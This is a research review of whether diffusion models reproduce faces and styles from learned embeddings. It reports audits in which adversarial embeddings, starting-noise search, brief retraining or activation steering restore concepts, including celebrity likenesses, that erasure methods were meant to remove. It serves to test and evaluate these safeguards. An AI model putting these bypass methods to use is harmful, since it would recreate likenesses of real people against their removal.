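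Ren and colleagues also tried textual inversion with van Gogh's paintings, following a suggestion by Pham and colleagues. Textual inversion, which changes only the embedding, produced van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed in the photograph-only model. That model could learn the style from the same paintings when training could change the denoiser.

The failure is informative, but it involved only one artist, and Ren and colleagues judged it by eye. Their model also trained on far fewer images than Stable Diffusion and used a different text encoder, so the lack of art in its training data may not be the only reason it failed.

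The result might not carry over to faces, which could be easier or harder to reproduce than painting styles. In one respect, they should be easier. The photograph-only model had to learn paint textures and brushwork from almost no examples, whereas a model trained without one person's photographs has still trained on many other faces. An embedding only has to direct it to a new combination of features it has already learned.

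A likeness requires more precision than a style. A portrait with the right skin tone and hair but the wrong arrangement of features would show someone else. Viewers can recognise a painter's colour and brushwork even if the arrangement is wrong, because they appear all over a painting. The painter Alan Kenny, who let Ren and colleagues adapt the model to 11 of his works, saw himself "very strongly" in the results and thought that friends would recognise his style, although he found the compositions weak.

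Ren and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can reproduce a particular subject, in this case a barn. They used DreamBooth to fit the photograph-only model to seven pictures of the barn and then generated the barn in new settings. DreamBooth changes the model's weights too, and the photographs the model was originally trained on presumably included many other buildings.

The photograph-only model couldn't provide a fair test with faces. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced the model's source collection, reports that researchers at Meta blurred the faces in every photograph. The denoiser had therefore trained on hardly any clear faces, so if it failed to draw Ana, the reason might just be that it had never learned to draw anyone.

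## Embeddings learned for absent and for erased concepts

The van Gogh embedding that failed in the photograph-only model was a single case, but Pham and colleagues had already tried two similar tests. They wanted to use learned embeddings to check whether an erased concept was still in a model. This check works only if an embedding can't produce a concept the model never learned, so they first fitted embeddings to things that were rare or missing in the training data.

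### Film characters and a missing digit

Pham and colleagues chose four film characters and searched LAION-5B, the largest of the LAION lists, for similar pictures. They found many pictures of Sonic the Hedgehog and of Miles Morales, a teenage Spider-Man, including many duplicates. They found few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099, from a film released after LAION-5B. They then fitted an embedding to each character on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 were much worse than those for Sonic and Miles Morales.

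The other test used two small diffusion models trained on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero. An embedding fitted to pictures of zeros worked worse in the model trained without them. This comparison is better controlled than the one with film characters, because the missing digit was the only intended difference between the models.

Both tests are evidence against the idea that a learned embedding can make a fixed model draw anything, but they cover only four characters and one digit. Pham and colleagues judged the results by eye and gave no recognition rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. Worse results also don't rule out a recognisable likeness, since people may recognise an imperfect one.

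The film characters differed in design as well as in their number of training pictures. Sonic has a simple shape and bold colours, while Spider-Man 2099 wears a detailed costume that may be harder to reproduce. Spider-Man 2099 had also appeared in comics since 1992, so the search may have missed older drawings of him.

Neither test used a real person. The film characters are closer to that case than a missing digit is, because Stable Diffusion had presumably trained on many pictures of the ordinary Spider-Man. Those pictures weren't enough for it to produce a good picture of the 2099 version, but a new person's face may differ less from the faces in the training set than the 2099 costume does from the usual one.

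### Two actors after erasure

In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues tested seven concept-erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the actors Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie as the concepts to erase. For each actor and method, they generated 500 pictures from a prompt containing the actor's name and 500 from the same prompt with a learned embedding in place of the name. They fitted each embedding to 25 photographs, rather than the usual three to five. The table shows how often a celebrity-recognition program identified the right actor, averaged over the two.

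| Erasure method | Changes the weights? | From the name (%) | From a learned embedding (%) |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | Yes | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | Yes | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative Prompt | No | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No | 5.0 | 72.3 |

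Before erasure, the actors' names produced the right actor in 91% of pictures. After erasure, the average across the seven methods fell to about 8%, and one method, Negative Prompt, accounted for most of the remaining correct pictures. Pham and colleagues report that learned embeddings raised the average to 67%, although their figures for the seven methods average 66%.

Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion steer the denoising process away from a concept without changing the model's weights. The model therefore still had whatever it had learned about the actors, and the embeddings only had to overcome the steering. The other five methods are more informative because they change the weights. Their average rose from 1.5% with the actor's name to 63% with an embedding.

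These rates measure how often the program recognised the actor, not how close the likeness was. The program can name only celebrities it has learned to recognise, so it may label a man who looks somewhat like Pitt as Pitt. The original model also drew both actors reliably from their names, so the results provide little evidence about people with few training photographs.

Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods work more like input filters, which block certain prompts but leave the concept in the model. As further evidence, they learned embeddings of van Gogh's style on erased models and found that these embeddings also produced his style in the original model. The erased and original models therefore respond similarly to the same vector, as expected if erasure changed little beyond the response to his name.

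### What a recovery rate can show

The embeddings were learned from photographs of the actors, so a high recovery rate doesn't by itself show that their likenesses survived erasure. Estimating how much survived requires comparing the erased model with one that was never trained on images of them.

Let $r$ be the share of pictures in which a learned embedding produces the person's face. A rough estimate of how much of training's contribution survives erasure is then

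$$s=\frac{r_{\text{erased}}-r_{\text{never}}}{r_{\text{original}}-r_{\text{never}}}.$$

Suppose the embedding succeeds in 90% of pictures from the original model and 66% from the erased one. If it succeeds in only 5% from the model that never trained on the person, $s$ is 61/85, or 72%, and erasure has left most of the likeness in place. If that rate is 60%, $s$ is 6/30, or 20%. If it is 66%, $s$ is 0, and the erased model does no better than the one that never trained on the person, which is what complete erasure should achieve.

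The results for film characters and digits suggest that $r_{\text{never}}$ is low for those subjects, but they don't establish that it is low for faces. None of Pham and colleagues' experiments with people used a model trained without images of them.

In their tests on objects, the original model produced a cassette player that the object classifier recognised in only 6.4% of pictures. With learned embeddings, the erased models succeeded in 2.4% to 9.4% of pictures. For French horns, which the original model drew almost perfectly, the embeddings succeeded in 59% to 99%. Embeddings therefore seem to depend on what the model can already draw. But cassette players are common online, so the low rate may reflect a strict classifier more than missing training images.

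Researchers seldom use a model retrained without the concept, partly because of the cost. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) treats the images such a model would produce as the ground truth for erasure, but says that retraining was too expensive. CLIP's training data is also not public, so outside researchers can't repeat its training with one concept left out.

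Testing different people would take less computation than changing the model. Researchers could choose people who were very unlikely to be in either training set, such as private individuals, and fit embeddings to the same number of photographs of them as of the erased celebrities. They should use the erased model for both groups, since erasure may have made it worse at drawing faces in general. A celebrity-recognition program couldn't score the results for people it wasn't trained to recognize, so the test would need to measure face similarity and compare it with a baseline from unrelated people of similar appearance.

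### Erasure that withstood learned embeddings

Later audits used a wider range of tests and found some erasure methods much harder to reverse. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (NeurIPS 2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three painting styles, but no people. They fitted each embedding to 100 pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object and, as a measure of side effects, other concepts that the method should preserve.

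| Erasure method | Erased object, from its name (%) | Erased object, from a learned embedding (%) | Other concepts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD, U-Net version | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

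All seven methods look successful when the model is prompted only with the erased concept's name. With a learned embedding, the erased concepts reappear at rates from 0.6% to 71%. The methods most resistant to this also did the most damage to other concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), another evaluation of erasure, likewise concludes that existing methods don't adequately preserve the quality of a model's pictures.

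Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. A method can steer the model away from a concept without removing what the model has learned about it, or it can make the model much less likely to produce the concept under any guidance. They place UCE and both versions of ESD mainly in the first group and gradient ascent in the second, although some methods don't fit clearly into either.

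Gradient ascent reverses the usual training, making the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target. Its low recovery rate shows that an embedding fitted to 100 pictures can't always make a model draw an object, even if the model still draws other things. General damage probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the model still produced other concepts about half the time. But the model was trained specifically to do badly on the target, so it may draw the target worse than a model that never trained on it. It therefore can't replace the missing control.

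Lu and colleagues also tested whether erased concepts returned without a learned embedding. In one test, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and a model with the concept erased finished the picture. A classifier recognised the concept in 62% of pictures finished by the UCE model, 21% for STEREO and 3% for gradient ascent. The figure for STEREO fell to 3% when the original model carried out only the first five steps.

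In another test, they covered part of a picture and had the erased model fill it in. The task-vector model had mostly withstood learned embeddings, but it still restored recognisable parts of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Adding extra noise during generation also brought back a church in some cases where a learned embedding had failed. Resistance to one test doesn't guarantee resistance to the others. The partly finished pictures also supplied information about the target, as reference photographs do.

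Where an embedding comes from also matters. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the target object appeared in the following shares of pictures:

| Erasure method | From the name (%) | Embedding fitted on the erased model (%) | Embedding moved from the original model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 26.5 | 91.1 | 41.2 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 90.4 | 35.7 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 56.0 | 12.4 |

An embedding learned on the original model can fail in an erased model that can still draw the object. Someone who tested only such embeddings would overestimate how much the erasure had removed. Receler, which trains against inputs that might bring the concept back, did best, but an embedding fitted on the erased model still produced the object in more than half the pictures.

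Weng and colleagues fitted each embedding to a single picture that Stable Diffusion had generated, so the original model could certainly draw it. This makes their test easier than one that uses new photographs, such as Pham and colleagues' test. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that their search for text vectors reproduced the model's own pictures faster than photographs from other sources.

### Searching for the starting noise

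Two other audits searched for starting noise, rather than an embedding, that would make an erased model produce a given picture. The starting noise has about 21 times as many numbers as a word embedding, so the search itself could supply more of the likeness.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, including churches, parachutes and van Gogh's style, but no people. For each picture of an erased concept, they estimated the noise that would lead to it, ran the erased model from that noise and compared the result with the original. They also checked whether the noise was the kind the model would normally start from. If $z$ is a noise vector of $D$ numbers, its negative log-likelihood is

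$$\text{NLL}(z)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}z_i^2+\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Ordinary noise made up of 16,384 numbers scores about 23,250, and about two-thirds of samples fall within 90 of that. A model that draws its starting noise at random would almost never draw noise with a score far from this range.

The erased models reproduced the pictures well, usually from noise not much more unusual than the noise needed for ordinary photographs from COCO. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far the scores for each set of pictures were from those of ordinary noise, then divided the distance for the erased concept by the distance for the COCO photographs. The largest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after erasure with ESD, and many ratios were close to the unaltered model's. The researchers concluded that the models retained the erased concepts.

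However, their definition of memory is unusually broad, covering anything a model can generate, "regardless of whether that image was part of the training process". By this definition, a model could count as remembering a church even if it had never trained on one. The results may show only that Stable Diffusion can reconstruct most ordinary pictures, including those of erased concepts, much as Ma and colleagues' face model reproduced some held-out portraits.

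Rusanovsky and colleagues tested one picture that was almost certainly not in the model's training data. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and searched for noise that would reproduce the result. The best noise scored 23,890, far outside the normal range, compared with 23,050 for the intact church, and the reproduction was poor. The search therefore doesn't work equally well for every picture. But a scrambled church is an unusual picture, so this result is only weak evidence about an ordinary portrait of an unfamiliar person.

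### Taylor Swift from an untrained network

In *TINA+* (August 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested the starting-noise approach on the celebrities Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert. They used 50 pictures of each, all generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 before erasure. A picture counted as a success if the recognition program that Pham and colleagues had used identified the right person.

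After erasure with ESD, the search recovered Swift's likeness in 96% of cases, Musk's in 98% and Lambert's in 94%. After erasure with STEREO, the rates were 94%, 46% and 64%. Five prompt-based attacks failed completely against STEREO for all three celebrities, so a developer who tested only such attacks might have concluded that the likenesses were gone.

Xiang and colleagues tested learned embeddings on other concepts, but not on these celebrities. They found that Pham and colleagues' embeddings rarely worked against STEREO, with success rates of 4% for van Gogh's style and 2% for the tench, a fish. The starting-noise search reached 46% and 66%. Against ESD, an automatic classifier found van Gogh's style in only 8% of the pictures made with the embeddings, whereas the people who rated Pham and colleagues' pictures had found that embeddings restored erased styles well. The different ways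 of judging the pictures may partly explain this disagreement.

As a control, Xiang and colleagues replaced the trained denoiser with one whose weights were random. This network had never been trained on anything, so it couldn't contain Taylor Swift's likeness. A standard search for starting noise still produced pictures that the program recognised as Swift in 86% of cases, compared with 88% for their own earlier method. For van Gogh's style, the rates were 48% and 60%.

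The likeness must have come from the target pictures, which the search had encoded in the supposed noise. To detect this, Xiang and colleagues used the sum of the squared values in the noisy latent, which they call its energy. If $z_0$ is the clean latent and $z_t$ is the latent after adding noise, the expected energy is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D.$$

As $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero, the picture fades and the energy should approach $D$, the total for pure noise. With the untrained network, the energy fell far below the expected level, so the search hadn't produced ordinary noise. TINA+ penalises such low energy. With this penalty, the search no longer recovered Swift or van Gogh's style from the untrained network in any test case, but it still worked on the erased models.

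This control rules out the most obvious false positives, but an untrained network can't draw any face, so the control doesn't show what would happen in a model trained on millions of faces but never on Swift's. Such a model might reproduce her portrait from noise with normal energy, just as it might any other stranger's. The high rates after erasure could then reflect a general ability to draw faces rather than what the model had learned about Swift.

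The method also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After ESD had erased parachutes from the model, the method brought them back in 42 of 50 cases, whereas ordinary prompts never did. The problem is therefore not limited to Stable Diffusion's original design, although Xiang and colleagues did not test whether the method could recover people's likenesses on PixArt.

### Retraining the model or changing its activations

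Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested the erasure methods UCE and ESD by briefly retraining the erased models, either with DreamBooth on a few reference pictures or by reversing the ESD training. The erased concepts often returned with considerable visual detail. They argue that if small changes to the weights and the prompt can bring a concept back, the erasure did not remove it.

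That standard may be too strict. DreamBooth was designed to teach a model new subjects, so even a model that had never seen a person might fail the test after a little training. A better test would measure how much faster the erased model learns the person than a model that never trained on them. If both need the same photographs and the same amount of training, the return of the likeness is not evidence that the erased model retained anything about the person.

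Liu and Zhang point out that personalisation methods such as DreamBooth make it easy to put an erased concept back into a model. Anyone who can change the model's weights and has photographs of a person may be able to restore that person's likeness, even if the erasure was complete.

A more recent audit changes the denoiser's internal activations without altering its weights or the prompts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (November 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They compared prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and identified features that responded less strongly to cats after erasure than in the original model. They then added the original response back to the erased model while it generated new scenes.

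The audit covered six erasure methods and thirteen concepts: four objects, four painting styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations, 67 were suitable for testing. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat randomly chosen ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They used two rules for choosing which layers to change. They recovered the concept in 22 cases with one rule, in 37 with the other, and in 40 with at least one of the two.

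Recovery was much more common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 cases) than for styles and copyrighted material (14 of 39). Spider-Man was recovered in three of five cases and Pikachu in one of six. The audit included no real people, so these recognisable characters are its closest test of personal likeness.

The total of 40 probably overstates how reliably the method works, because it combines the better results of two rules and because Shi and colleagues had looked at some of the test scenes while developing the audit. In a fresh test of cats erased with UCE, the chosen features produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features. People judging a separate sample found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. In a small test on the newer model Flux, a dog breed appeared in 11 of 48 pictures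 with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Shi and colleagues also tried adding the features of the wrong concept. Under the more successful rule, this produced the target in 4% of pictures on average, compared with 40% for the right features and 2% for random ones. The erased models' output therefore depended on features specific to the target, not just on having their activations disturbed.

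However, the added features came from the original model and could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it, so they may have supplied much of the missing information. A model retrained from scratch without cats wouldn't be a simple control either. Its internal features would probably be arranged differently, so adding the original model's cat features could fail even if the new model could draw cats. Shi and colleagues say it is still unresolved how much information about a concept remains after erasure.

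## Embeddings learned for private individuals

The erasure tests lacked a comparison with people the model had never trained on. Research on face personalisation comes close to providing one. Researchers in this field want to let ordinary users put themselves into generated pictures, so they have fitted embeddings to hundreds of faces, including some that were probably or certainly missing from Stable Diffusion's training data.

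### Textual inversion on faces

Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion and tested it mainly on objects, such as mugs and toys, and on artistic styles. They did not measure facial likeness. They warned that personalised models could help people forge pictures of private individuals, but thought that their model "does not currently preserve identity to the extent where this is a concern". The embedding tended to capture a subject's general character but miss its precise shape, which matters a great deal for a face.

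Gal and colleagues tried between 1 and 25 photographs of a sculpture and got the best results with about five. Using two or three word vectors for one subject didn't improve the resemblance. However, they measured resemblance with CLIP, which is not very sensitive to shape, so more vectors could still help with faces.

Later researchers measured likeness with face-recognition networks, but a high score can be misleading. In *Beyond Inserting*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) fitted embeddings to a single photograph of each person. With textual inversion, the new word influenced almost the whole picture, because its vector had also encoded the background and the position of the face. When they asked for the person enjoying a cup of latte, the model drew the face and left out the cup.

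Textual inversion had an average face similarity of 0.38 across a range of prompts. The average fell to 0.18 when Li and colleagues scored every picture that didn't match its prompt well enough as zero, so much of the apparent likeness came from pictures that didn't show the requested scene.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization*, traced this problem to the learned vector. They fitted an embedding to 16 photographs of the actor Henry Cavill. During fitting, the vector grew much longer than those of ordinary words such as "man", and different prompts containing it became more alike. The pictures looked more like Cavill but were less likely to match the prompt, which described him writing in a red notebook. Cavill is famous and was probably in the training data, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a private individual.

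### New faces from celebrities' names

Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, looked for embeddings that behave more like names. They collected the names of about 1,500 celebrities and kept the 691 whom Stable Diffusion could draw well. They took two input vectors from each name, roughly one for the first name and one for the surname.

For each of the two positions, they calculated the average vector and the main directions in which the names differ. They describe a new person as the average plus a weighted mix of these directions:

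$$\hat v_k=\bar c_k+\sum_{j=1}^{512}\alpha_{k,j}\,b_{k,j},\qquad k=1,2.$$

Here $\bar c_k$ is the average vector at position $k$, the $b_{k,j}$ are the directions and the $\alpha_{k,j}$ are their weights. Each of the two positions has 512 weights, so 1,024 numbers describe a person. A small extra network calculates the weights from a face-recognition vector, and the researchers fit this network to one photograph. The text encoder and denoiser don't change.

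Mixing names in this way produces plausible people. A vector made of 60% Robert Downey and 40% Barack Obama produced a new face, which Stable Diffusion could show playing the guitar or eating bread in front of the Eiffel Tower. One would expect this if the model has learned how faces vary. If it could only retrieve the faces of known people, the mixture should have produced one of the two men or no coherent face.

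Yuan and colleagues tested Celeb Basis on synthetic portraits from StyleGAN, an older image generator. Its average face similarity was 0.21, and textual inversion's was 0.30. But 100 people who rated the pictures for identity on a scale from one to five gave Celeb Basis an average of 3.37 and textual inversion 2.55. Textual inversion often reproduced the input portrait too closely, which can raise the similarity score without producing a useful new picture.

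In *MagicNaming*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) predict a name-like embedding directly from a photograph. They collected about 810,000 LAION photographs of 42,000 celebrities and trained a network to predict, from each person's face, the text encoder's output for their name. Given a stranger's photograph, the network predicts the output that a name for that face might have. They insert this prediction into an SDXL prompt without changing SDXL's weights.

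MagicNaming's generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.40 to the reference photograph. Blending the predicted embeddings of two people produced invented faces that stayed consistent from one picture to the next. Each embedding consists of eight vectors of 2,048 numbers (16,384 in all) and bypasses the text encoder, so these results don't show that one ordinary word vector of 768 numbers would be enough.

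Results from both methods suggest that a model builds a new face by combining features it has learned from other people, using the photograph to determine which ones. A person doesn't need to resemble any one celebrity for this to work.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Celeb Basis uses 512 of the 768 possible directions at each position, so it excludes only a third of them. It also limits the size of the weights, which keeps the embedding close to the average name and may matter as much as the choice of directions. The similarity was 0.11 with 64 directions, 0.07 with 256, 0.22 with 512 and 0.08 with all 768. These uneven results don't show how many directions a likeness needs.

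### Finding a better embedding

Comparing search methods on the same model can help show whether a poor likeness means that no suitable embedding exists or that the search failed to find one.

*Cross Initialization for Face Personalization of Text-to-Image Models* (Pang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that textual inversion can produce a vector 100 times as long as the one it starts from. The paper's method averages the embeddings of celebrities' names, passes the average through the text encoder, and starts the search from the result, discouraging it from moving far away. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one photograph of each face, the average similarity was 0.25, compared with 0.21 for both textual inversion and Celeb Basis. Participants preferred the method's pictures to those from textual inversion 78% of the time.

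NeTI, another method that changes only the embedding, scored 0.38 in the same test. But its pictures tended not to follow the rest of the prompt, so they were less useful as new portraits.

In *Face2Diffusion for Fast and Editable Face Personalization*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2024) trained a network on portraits of other people to convert a face into two word vectors. They designed it to separate identity from pose, expression and background. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, images generated from these vectors had an average similarity of 0.31 to the input faces, compared with 0.17 for textual inversion and 0.16 for Celeb Basis.

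Stable Diffusion's weights were the same in all three cases, so there were embeddings that gave a better likeness than the ones textual inversion found. Face2Diffusion needed a separate network to find its embedding, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because the image model receives only the resulting word vectors.

Li and colleagues developed a more flexible embedding with five pairs of vectors, one pair for each of five stages of denoising. In plain portraits, its average similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.34 for textual inversion and 0.49 for DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights. Over a wider range of prompts, it scored 0.37. Its ten vectors contain 7,680 numbers, so it's a less strict test than a single word vector, but it still leaves the denoiser unchanged.

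These results weaken the conclusion of *PIDiff* (2025) that text embeddings alone can't preserve a person's identity. That conclusion is based on comparisons with particular methods, including textual inversion, and their failure doesn't show that every possible embedding would fail.

### Methods that add to or change the model

Methods that add to or change the image model's weights can't be used to test whether the model can reproduce someone absent from its training set, because they train it on that person's photographs. These methods include DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, which changes part of the cross-attention layers.

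Face-encoder adapters can leave the original weights unchanged but give the denoiser another source of information. IP-Adapter, for example, adds cross-attention layers that use features from a photograph:

$$Z_{\text{new}}=\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)+\lambda\,\text{Attention}(Q,K',V').$$

Here $K'$ and $V'$ are keys and values computed from the photograph, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added part. The new layers learned how to use these features by training on other images. A good likeness may therefore depend on what the adapter learned or on information that couldn't pass through the text embedding.

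Arc2Face, which *Arc2Avatar* (2025) uses to create 3D heads, generates consistent portraits of a person from a face-recognition vector of only 512 numbers. Its developers fine-tuned the text encoder to accept such vectors and trained the model on a very large collection of faces. Its success shows that a short vector can specify a face to a model trained to use it, but unmodified Stable Diffusion has had no such training.

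*ID-EA* (2025) also adds face-recognition features to textual inversion. It pairs the resulting embedding with a trained adapter, so the full system's performance doesn't show what the embedding can do alone.

*Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes UniID, a system that adds a learned text embedding and an adapter to SDXL. The average similarity was 0.19 with the embedding alone, 0.23 with the adapter alone and 0.47 with both.

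The embedding could score higher than 0.19, because UniID weakens it so that the model still follows the prompt. At full strength, the embedding alone reproduced the input portrait almost exactly, but without the requested scene. It could therefore convey a close likeness, but not in varied new pictures.

### How close is the likeness?

The table compares the main results. Each method received one photograph per person. "Fixed" means that the method did not change the original image model's weights or add layers to it.

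| Method | Image model | Test faces | Photographs per person | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Textual inversion (Yuan and colleagues) | Fixed | Synthetic portraits | 1 | 0.30 |
| Celeb Basis (Yuan and colleagues) | Fixed | Synthetic portraits | 1 | 0.21 |
| Cross Initialization (Pang and colleagues) | Fixed | 200 celebrity portraits | 1 | 0.25 |
| Face2Diffusion (Shiohara and Yamasaki) | Fixed | 100 faces from videos | 1 | 0.31 |
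| Five-stage embedding (Li and colleagues) | Fixed | Synthetic and celebrity portraits | 1 | 0.37 |
| MagicNaming (Zhao and colleagues) | Fixed | People SDXL couldn't draw by name | 1 | 0.40 |
| UniID, embedding only (Pang and colleagues) | Fixed | Recent and synthetic portraits | 1 | 0.19 |
| UniID, complete system (Pang and colleagues) | Adapter added | Recent and synthetic portraits | 1 | 0.47 |
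| MagicNaming with LoRA (Zhao and colleagues) | Weights changed | People SDXL couldn't draw by name | 1 | 0.50 |
| DreamBooth (Shiohara and Yamasaki) | Weights changed | 100 faces from videos | 1 | 0.35 |
| Two real photographs of one person (Verma and colleagues) | – | Public figures | – | At least 0.56 |

The last row is only a rough guide because the studies used different face-recognition networks. Shiohara and Yamasaki scored Face2Diffusion's pictures with three networks and got averages of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.53. They also plotted scores for pairs of real photographs but gave no average for pairs showing the same person.

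The prompts also affect the similarity scores. A face in a full-length scene takes up fewer pixels than one in a portrait, and the software has to crop and enlarge it before comparing it with the reference photograph. Li and colleagues say this lowers the score, so some of the difference between generated pictures and real photographs may come from the size of the face in the image.

With these cautions, an embedding alone seems to produce a moderate likeness in new scenes and a better one in simple portraits. Its typical scores are similar to those Stable Diffusion gets when prompted with the names of well-known people. Many of the pictures would probably resemble the person, but not closely enough to pass for photographs of them.

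Average scores also understate what a user could get by choosing among several pictures. Shiohara and Yamasaki generated up to 16 pictures for each face and prompt and scored only the best one, using a measure that combined likeness with how well the picture matched the prompt. Face2Diffusion's advantage over the other methods grew as the number of pictures increased.

None of the studies reports how strangers who look alike would score on the measures in the table. On a separate measure of identity consistency, Zhao and colleagues found that SDXL scored 0.34 when given only the names of people it couldn't draw reliably, compared with 0.56 for MagicNaming. A model could therefore score fairly high on that measure with little information about the person's face.

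### Were the people absent from the training data?

Most of these studies don't establish that their test faces were missing from LAION. Li and colleagues assume that LAION has no pictures of people who aren't famous, but some of their test faces come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Pang and colleagues tested Cross Initialization on the same collection. These results show how well an embedding works, but they are weak evidence about private individuals.

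Shiohara and Yamasaki took their test faces from FaceForensics++, a research collection made largely from YouTube videos. Some of these people may also have photographs in LAION. Zhao and colleagues chose people whom SDXL couldn't draw from their names, but a model can train on someone's photographs without learning to associate the face with the name, as the research on imitation thresholds shows. None of these studies describes a search of LAION for the faces it tested.

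For UniID, Pang and colleagues used 50 portraits that individual users had recently uploaded to Unsplash, a public photography site, and 50 synthetic faces. They avoided celebrities because their photographs were likely to be in the training data. The recent portraits were probably not in SDXL's original training data, but older pictures of the same people could have been.

We can be more certain that a synthetic face is absent from the training set, because a newly generated person doesn't exist and can't have other photographs in LAION. In Yuan and colleagues' test, embeddings still produced moderate likenesses of such people. The poor results that Pham and colleagues got for an absent film character therefore don't mean that an embedding must fail for every absent person.

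Synthetic faces have limits too. StyleGAN learned from photographs of real people, so a face it generates could closely resemble someone whose pictures were also in LAION. Generators also tend to produce common features more reliably than rare ones, so a synthetic face may be easier for Stable Diffusion to draw than the face of a randomly chosen private individual.

Celeb Basis had the same average similarity, 0.207, on Yuan and colleagues' synthetic faces and Pang and colleagues' celebrity portraits, even though Stable Diffusion had probably trained on images of many of the celebrities. But the studies used different prompts and different versions of Stable Diffusion, so the comparison is rough and doesn't show that training on a person makes no difference.

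The best available evidence suggests that a learned embedding can produce some likeness of a person whose images weren't in the training set, but it doesn't establish how reliably this works for real private individuals.

### Unusual faces and under-represented groups

The average scores don't show whether these methods work equally well for everyone. Yuan and colleagues show examples of Celeb Basis on people of different races but don't report scores by race. The other studies don't break down their scores by ethnicity, age or facial difference either.

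Results may be uneven across groups. Celeb Basis excluded the names of people whom Stable Diffusion drew poorly, such as Stephen Chow, a Hong Kong actor and director whose generated face looked quite different from his photographs. If the model draws fewer people from a particular group well, the remaining names may provide less information about how faces in that group vary.

A mix of the 691 celebrities' names may also be unable to reproduce rare features, such as a scar or an unusual facial structure, because these may not vary much among the celebrities. Even the celebrities' own generated portraits sometimes had exaggerated features, which Yuan and colleagues say limits the likeness their method can achieve.

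Face-recognition networks can introduce further errors. An early version of Face2Diffusion used a standard recognition network and generated some people with the wrong apparent sex, which Shiohara and Yamasaki attributed to the network discarding too much visual detail. Celeb Basis uses such a network to describe the input face, and Yuan and colleagues used one of the same type to score the result. If neither network encodes a scar, a portrait without it could still receive a high score.

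## Whether a likeness is held in CLIP, in the denoiser or in the embedding

Stable Diffusion 1's denoiser was trained on images from LAION's public lists, and its CLIP text encoder on a separate collection that OpenAI has not made public. If a developer deleted every photograph of Ana from the LAION data and retrained the denoiser, the text encoder would keep whatever it had learned about her from OpenAI's collection. Replacing the text encoder would leave the denoiser's weights unchanged.

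Removing a person from such a model therefore requires knowing what each part contributes to their likeness.

### Testing whether CLIP can match a face to a name

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, devised a test that doesn't require access to the training data. The tester needs some photographs of a person, the person's name and a long list of other names. CLIP compares each photograph with each name, placed in a sentence such as "a photo of a person named ...", and the closest match counts as its guess:

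$$\hat z_{m,n}=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x_m),\,f_{\text{text}}(p_n(z_k))\big).$$

Here $x_m$ is a photograph, $p_n(z_k)$ is sentence $n$ with name $k$ filled in, and $f_{\text{img}}$ and $f_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Hintersdorf and colleagues call this test identity inference. They used 1,000 names, 21 sentences and up to 30 photographs of each person. For each sentence, they took the name CLIP chose most often across a person's photographs as the prediction. If the prediction was correct for at least one sentence, they inferred that the person was in the training data.

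To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers needed models whose training data they could check. They used three CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, and searched the captions for names. All 507 actors from a standard face collection appeared. The researchers then searched for 18 European actors who were less likely to feature on English-language websites, and found no captions for eight of them. They limited the test to people with fewer than 300 captions, which left 144 people whose names appeared in the captions and only eight whose names did not.

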